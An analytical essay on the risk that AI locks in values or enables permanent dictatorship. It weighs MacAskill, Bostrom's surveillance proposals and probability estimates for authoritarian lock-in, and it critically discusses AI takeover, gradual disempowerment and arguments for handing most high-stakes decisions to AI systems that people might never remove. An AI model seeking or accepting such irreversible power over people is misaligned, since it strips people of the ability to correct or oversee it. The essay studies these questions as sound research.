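A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI-run institutions had conflicting values. They might fight for ever, and natural selection would then shape the future much as it has shaped life on Earth. This would be a serious objection to MacAskill's argument if the powers were evenly matched and could attack each other. Our actions now might still affect the outcome, but nobody could predict whether for better or worse. The objection is much weaker if one power dominates or if defence is easy.

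Ord's calculations also give far more weight to lasting effects than to bringing progress forward. Advancing all of human progress by a year would be valuable, but that value doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, whereas the value of preventing an existential catastrophe grows with both that length and how good each year would be.

### What might be worth locking in

If present choices can last, people could also use them to make good things permanent. A ban on weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest to justify. If the chance of a war that ends civilisation were 0.2% a year, the chance of one within 1,000 years would be about 86%. A treaty that any government can abandon reduces that risk only until one does. MacAskill thinks an AI-enforced treaty could spare both sides the losses of conflict, though it need not last for ever.

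Rights and elections are also attractive because they let people correct their mistakes. Permanently protecting free speech and elections doesn't determine what people will say or who will win. But if voters may abolish a free political order, and a dictatorship could be permanent, the free order is unlikely to last.

A list of rights has to specify who holds them. The citizens of ancient Athens voted on their laws but excluded women and slaves. If they had built machines that enforced their constitution forever, they would have made that exclusion permanent along with the voting.

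The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that we are probably making serious moral mistakes. Almost every past society discriminated cruelly, fought needless wars or tortured people, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get morality right. Our indifference to the suffering of wild animals may be one such mistake, and our treatment of digital minds may be another. If digital minds turn out to be conscious and vastly outnumber humans, a constitution that reserved rights for biological people could cause harm on an unprecedented scale.

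Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* argues that our own utopia would probably look abhorrent to wiser descendants, because people since Plato have confidently described perfect societies that look dystopian to us.

This is a good argument against locking in a detailed picture of the good life. It is weaker against narrow prohibitions, since our descendants are unlikely to conclude that anyone should be free to make plague weapons. But enforcing that prohibition would require an authority able to inspect every laboratory on Earth, which could also use its power for other purposes.

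MacAskill and Ord have proposed a middle course, the "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then debate at length what kind of society to build. This avoids choosing an answer now, but somebody would have to prevent wars and seizures of power throughout the debate, then give up that control when it ended. A government that used each period of secure power to obtain a longer one might never decide that the debate was over.

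### Whose values a dictator would fix

A person who fixed the values of the whole world would probably not be typical. MacAskill argues that people who seek and win absolute power are more likely to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He thinks they are more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad with that power, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment.

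If one person in a hundred had these traits strongly, and such people were 20 times as likely as others to become world dictator, about one world dictator in six would have them. Even a modest chance of a sadistic ruler matters, because such a ruler could make the future worse than extinction.

The evidence about dictators' personalities is weak, since psychologists have had to judge most of them from a distance. How someone gains power should matter too, because a plotter has shown a willingness to betray people, while an heir may have done nothing that reveals their character. Dictatorships have also produced milder leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev.

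Nobody could make a dictator defend bad values in open debate, and even a dictator with decent values would lose what MacAskill calls gains from trade between moral views. If half of humanity cared mostly about life on Earth and the other half wanted to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, each side could take the part of the universe it cared about, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. A dictator who held one of these views would have no need to offer the other side its share.

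Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a human seizing power with an AI seizing power. An AI takeover would suggest that attempts to give the AI good values had failed badly. But humans can be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. A human takeover is therefore not obviously the better outcome.

### The defence of peaceful disempowerment

Some people deny that humans need to stay in charge for the future to go well. They compare humanity with the aristocracy, which lost much of its power during the industrial revolution:

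1. Economic growth can shrink one group's share of power without making its members worse off. Many aristocrats prospered under industrialisation, and most other people eventually gained a great deal.
2. People could likewise prosper alongside AI systems with different goals. Both sides could gain from trade, and the law could protect people's property as it now protects pensioners who no longer work.
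3. The AI systems might have interests that matter morally, as the interests of commoners did.
4. A peaceful and lawful shift of power to AI could therefore be good overall, much as it is good that children grow up and take over from their parents.

People could receive a small share of the world's income without being poor. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and people received only 1% of its income, they would together have ten times as much as now. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett objects that its definition of disempowerment doesn't distinguish a world like this, where people live very well, from one where they are oppressed.

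Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, because such systems could become wiser and kinder than any human and could decide faster in a crisis. On this view, the handover should wait until the systems are aligned, have consistent values, have proved themselves on smaller decisions and are willing to change their minds about morality. People could keep control of the solar system, and the AI systems could decide how to use the rest of the universe.

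Bentham's Bulldog compares rule by AI systems to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives. If people could never remove the AI systems, the arrangement would meet the definition of authoritarian rule, however well the systems treated them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a legal process for people to take power back if the handover came early. But by then AI systems might control the courts and the police, and the process would work only if those systems complied with it.

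To stop one company from building an AI that serves the company's own interests, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments act only when the leading models from several developers agree. This would help against an open attempt by one developer to take control, but less against the mistakes that different models tend to share.

The aristocracy is also a warning, because English landowners lost ground to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that this happened even though the landowners had the political connections and could see it happening. Kings once held absolute power but became figureheads.

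Those aristocrats were also protected because they needed the same food and air as the people around them and could become industrialists themselves. Humans might have little to offer machines that did every job better. An individual today is far weaker than the rest of society but can rely on laws that other people also need. Chimpanzees could not have protected their forests from humans by making laws. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers it unlikely that humans would survive for long once AI systems controlled a growing share of real resources.

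The defence succeeds against the view that a smaller human share of power is a catastrophe in itself, but it doesn't show that people would stay comfortable once they were no longer needed. It also depends on whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, handing them the future would be unlike transferring power to commoners or children, because the AI systems could not benefit from it.

### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

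In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom thinks civilisation might not have survived their discovery if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery.

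Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

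Punishment can't deter people who want to cause destruction even if it kills them. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 of them worldwide. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5% or 10%, because one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

He therefore considers what it would take to catch every one of them in time. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. A country that refused to take part could still be the source of a plague that killed billions, so some technologies might also require a global authority.

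Mass surveillance and a world government could make tyranny permanent. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology took hold in that government, people might never be allowed to try an alternative. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop.

The earlier calculations give very different results depending on the disaster. If surveillance cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points and raised the risk of a permanent, barely tolerable dictatorship by five, the changes would almost cancel out. But if a disaster halved the value of today's world for 50 years and then passed, the world would lose only 25 units of value. By this reasoning, it would be better to accept that disaster, which at Bostrom's threshold could kill 1.2 billion people,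 than to add even a 1 in 100,000 chance of the permanent dictatorship. Anyone who finds that conclusion monstrous has a reason not to rely on such calculations alone.

Bostrom doesn't say which danger is greater. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that critics often misread Bostrom as claiming we need mass surveillance, when he says only that certain inventions would make it necessary.

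Waiting until such an invention appears may not work. Building reliable surveillance would take years and negotiating a world authority could take decades, while instructions for a new weapon could spread online in hours. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use those powers. But a system built carefully in calm times might also prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic.

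His main safeguard is to require permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate, and to show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. This could stop a lone official from spying on opponents. It would offer little protection from a group that had taken over the government, because the group could appoint new members to each body.

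## How likely these outcomes are within 20 to 40 years

Whether heavy surveillance is worth its dangers depends partly on how likely permanent dictatorship is. Published estimates run from about 0.3% to over 50%. They differ mainly because they cover different outcomes and time periods.

### Caplan's 5%

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He reached this figure by judgement, without a model. He also gave probabilities under particular conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reproduces:

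| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| None | 5% |
| The same screening arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about world government. If the world could only either unite under a single state or keep at least as many countries as it has now, an overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of the single state. None of the conditions is about AI. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously.

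If the risk were the same every year, the chance that such a regime would emerge within 30 years would be

1 − 0.95^(30/1000) ≈ 0.15%

The same method gives about 0.1% for 20 years and 0.2% for 40. But AI is a reason to expect the rate to be uneven. If AI makes permanent rule possible for the first time, and the world then settles into either freedom or dictatorship within a few decades, much of the thousand-year risk could fall in this century. If half of it fell in the next 40 years, the chance over that period would be 2.5%, about twelve times the constant-rate figure.

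### The lower estimate from 80,000 Hours

For roughly the next century, 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it, and a 5% chance that they succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

In an earlier version of the profile, 80,000 Hours gave no figure but thought the risk was much lower than Caplan's 5%, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not last forever. This objection is weak because the regime Caplan imagined only has to last a thousand years.

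The 25% chance that anybody would try looks too low. Rulers have murdered rivals and whole religious communities to secure their position, and about half the world's countries are autocracies. Raising only this guess to 90% brings the total to 1.1%. The calculation also assumes a single attempt, although several leaders might try. With three independent attempts, each 5% likely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 14%.

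The 5% estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so citing it as a reason not to resist would be a mistake.

80,000 Hours now puts more emphasis on the broader danger of extreme power concentration, which it calls "among the most pressing issues in the world" in its profile of the problem. This is consistent with the lower estimate, since a small group could hold extreme power without being totalitarian and could later lose it.

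### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, covering the five years to September 2030. The scale included these examples:

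| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
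| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm in two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carried on as they were and one in which they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. For "power centralization", the average estimate was 18% without the precautions (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with them.

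"Loss of human agency" was a separate risk, and 127 of the experts claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five risks they rated most severe. With precautions, each of the 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and only five exceeded 10%. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so its figure was between 5% and 10%.

These results cover more than lock-in, so they are not a forecast of it. A risk could count as catastrophic because it cost $100 billion, even if every democracy survived. The study's definition of power centralization also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, defines loss of agency broadly enough to include people who delegate key decisions to AI and feel less able to shape their own lives, which could happen in a well-run democracy.

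Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be better classed with 100 million deaths than with one million. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously. Of all the experts, 23.5% put concentrated power among their top three concerns from the full list, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. But the study provides little evidence about how likely a permanent dictatorship is.

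### Why the numbers cannot simply be compared

Forecasting platforms have few questions about AI and authoritarian control. One related question with very little trading, *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?*, stood at 31% in May 2025. It covers only one country, doesn't mention AI, and would resolve yes even if the dictatorship later fell.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Conditions | Method |
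|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 5% | Totalitarian world government lasting 1,000 years or more | Emerges within 1,000 years | None | Personal judgement |
| 80,000 Hours, 0.3% | Stable totalitarianism | About a century | None | Three guesses multiplied |
| Saeri and colleagues, 18% | Catastrophic harm of any kind from power centralization | 5 years | No new precautions | Average of expert judgements |
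| Saeri and colleagues, 5% to 10% | Catastrophic harm of any kind from loss of human agency | 5 years | Pragmatic precautions | Average of expert judgements |
| Prediction market, 31% | Dictatorship in the United States | To 2100 | None | Trading |

The estimates still differ widely when converted to the same period. If the 18% chance in five years recurred in every later five-year period, the chance over 30 years would be about 70%, while Caplan's constant-rate figure for 30 years is 0.15%. Someone could believe both, because AI could cause a loss of $100 billion without anyone founding a world government.

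Two other figures are easy to misuse. The 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. MacAskill's one-third is how much he expects uncertainty about the future's value to shrink this century, not the probability of any particular outcome.

### A forecast in steps

Breaking the forecast into steps makes it easier to see what people disagree about. For a dictatorship that relies on AI, four things have to happen:

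1. AGI arrives within the next 30 years.
2. Alignment works well enough for the AI to serve a ruler.
3. A small group gains power that nobody else can resist.
4. Its hold persists, so that it is very unlikely ever to lose control.

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. The middle values give 2.1%, and the last two columns show how that result changes when only one step's value changes.

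| Step | Low | Middle | High | Total with this step low | Total with this step high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 40% | 80% | 95% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Alignment serves a ruler | 40% | 70% | 90% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Power concentrates | 3% | 15% | 50% | 0.4% | 7.0% |
| The hold persists | 2% | 25% | 70% | 0.2% | 5.9% |

The total ranges from about 0.01% using the low estimate for every step to 30% using the high estimates. Most of that range comes from the two political steps, because people can reasonably disagree about them by a factor of ten or more. Even if AGI were certain to arrive, the total using the middle estimates would rise only to 2.6%.

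The steps also depend on each other. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, one group pulls far ahead, so power has a 25% chance of concentrating and, if it does, a 40% chance of staying concentrated. If progress is slow, these chances are 5% and 10%. The averages are 15% and 25%, as in the middle column, but multiplying them gives too low an answer because fast progress makes power both more likely to concentrate and more likely to stay concentrated. Once power has concentrated, the chance that it stays that way is 35%, which raises the total from 2.1% to 2.9%.

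The middle values also give a 6.3% chance that a small group gains irresistible power and later loses it. This makes a temporary dictatorship three times as likely as a permanent one.

The sequence doesn't cover a takeover by misaligned AI or gradual disempowerment, which needs no ruler. Sienicki and Sienicki describe gradual disempowerment as a process in which people hand important decisions to AI, human agency erodes, and people then lose any realistic way to restore it. They decline to give a probability and argue that evidence for one step does not establish the others. There is far more evidence that people delegate to AI than that they would be unable to take power back, and the estimates for dictatorship can't make up for the missing evidence.

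### When AGI might arrive

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a concept close to AGI, by 2047. That is 21 years away, near the start of the 20-to-40-year period. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that the wording of a question can substantially change the answers.

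More recent forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel concern AI's effects rather than the arrival of AGI. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel disagreed widely about particular achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave a 30% chance.

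Besides solving problems of that kind, AGI would have to do ordinary jobs as cheaply as people do. But Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Progress that fast makes a low probability of AGI within 40 years hard to defend. The later steps offer better grounds for doubting that a permanent dictatorship will happen.

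### An estimate above 50%

A forum post from 2026 gives a 55% to 65% chance of "stable autocracy" or its functional equivalent within 20 years. The post defines this as at most ten entities controlling over 60% of the world's effective economic power, in a self-reinforcing way that ordinary democratic methods can't reverse.

The estimate draws on a simulation in which AI companies gain power as they get further ahead and replace more workers. The public notices the resulting unemployment after about 18 months, and laws follow about two and a half years later. Meanwhile, the companies' lobbying weakens those laws:

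effective response = strength of policy × (1 − capture)

where capture is the share of a policy's effect that lobbying removes. In the base case, the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027. The companies reach the 60% threshold in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers, and the effective response by then is below 8% in every scenario.

That result depends heavily on capture. If policy is at 60% of its full strength and lobbying removes 90% of the effect, the response is 6%. If lobbying can remove at most half, the response is at least 30%. The simulation bases capture on the growth of lobbying budgets, such as a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's spending between 2023 and 2024. But a young company's budget can easily multiply because it starts small, and higher spending doesn't guarantee more influence. The author calls this the least empirically grounded part of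 the model.

The simulation also treats the leading companies as roughly one bloc, although they compete with each other and the United States competes with China. The author gives another 15% to competing autocracies, 15% to successful reform, 10% to a sudden public awakening and 10% to physical limits on AI. Together with the probability of stable autocracy, these add up to more than 100%, so the estimates are consistent only if some of the outcomes overlap.

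The definition could also be met without authoritarian rule, since ten rival companies could control 60% of the economy while voters still chose their government. That concentration of wealth would be dangerous, but it would amount to authoritarian rule only if the companies could also prevent governments from regulating them or breaking them up, which the simulation largely assumes.

The post's best argument is about timing. People have usually organised against powerful companies while they could still strike or boycott. If mass unemployment is what alerts them to the danger, they may be losing the ability to do either by then. This is a good reason to worry about delay, but it isn't enough to put the probability above 50%. For the four steps above to have a combined probability of 60%, each would need a probability of about 88%, including the step at which a group's hold becomes permanent.

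A probability of a few per cent for authoritarian lock-in within 40 years seems easier to defend than 0.3% or 60%. The 0.3% estimate depends on the doubtful guess that leaders probably wouldn't try it, and the 60% estimate depends on equating concentrated economic power with permanent rule. The uncertainty is still large enough that a careful person could arrive at 0.5% or 15%.

### The record of AI forecasts

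Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they predicted 60%. Epoch AI originally put the result at 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6%. Forecasters can evidently do well on some questions a year ahead, though their largest errors here were forecasts that were too low.

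This record is a reason to raise the probability that AGI arrives within 40 years and to expect it sooner. Raising that probability from 60% to 90% would increase the overall probability of permanent dictatorship by half if the probabilities of the other steps stayed the same. Faster progress might also make concentration of power more likely by widening the leader's advantage or leaving governments less time to respond.

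Forecasters' record on AI benchmarks is much less useful for judging whether a ruler could take control and keep it. They can check benchmark forecasts within months, and scores usually keep rising. Politics has no comparable trend, because people who see a danger may act to prevent it. Even an entrenched leader can lose an election, as Hungary's did. There has never been an AI-enabled dictatorship, so nobody has a track record of predicting one.
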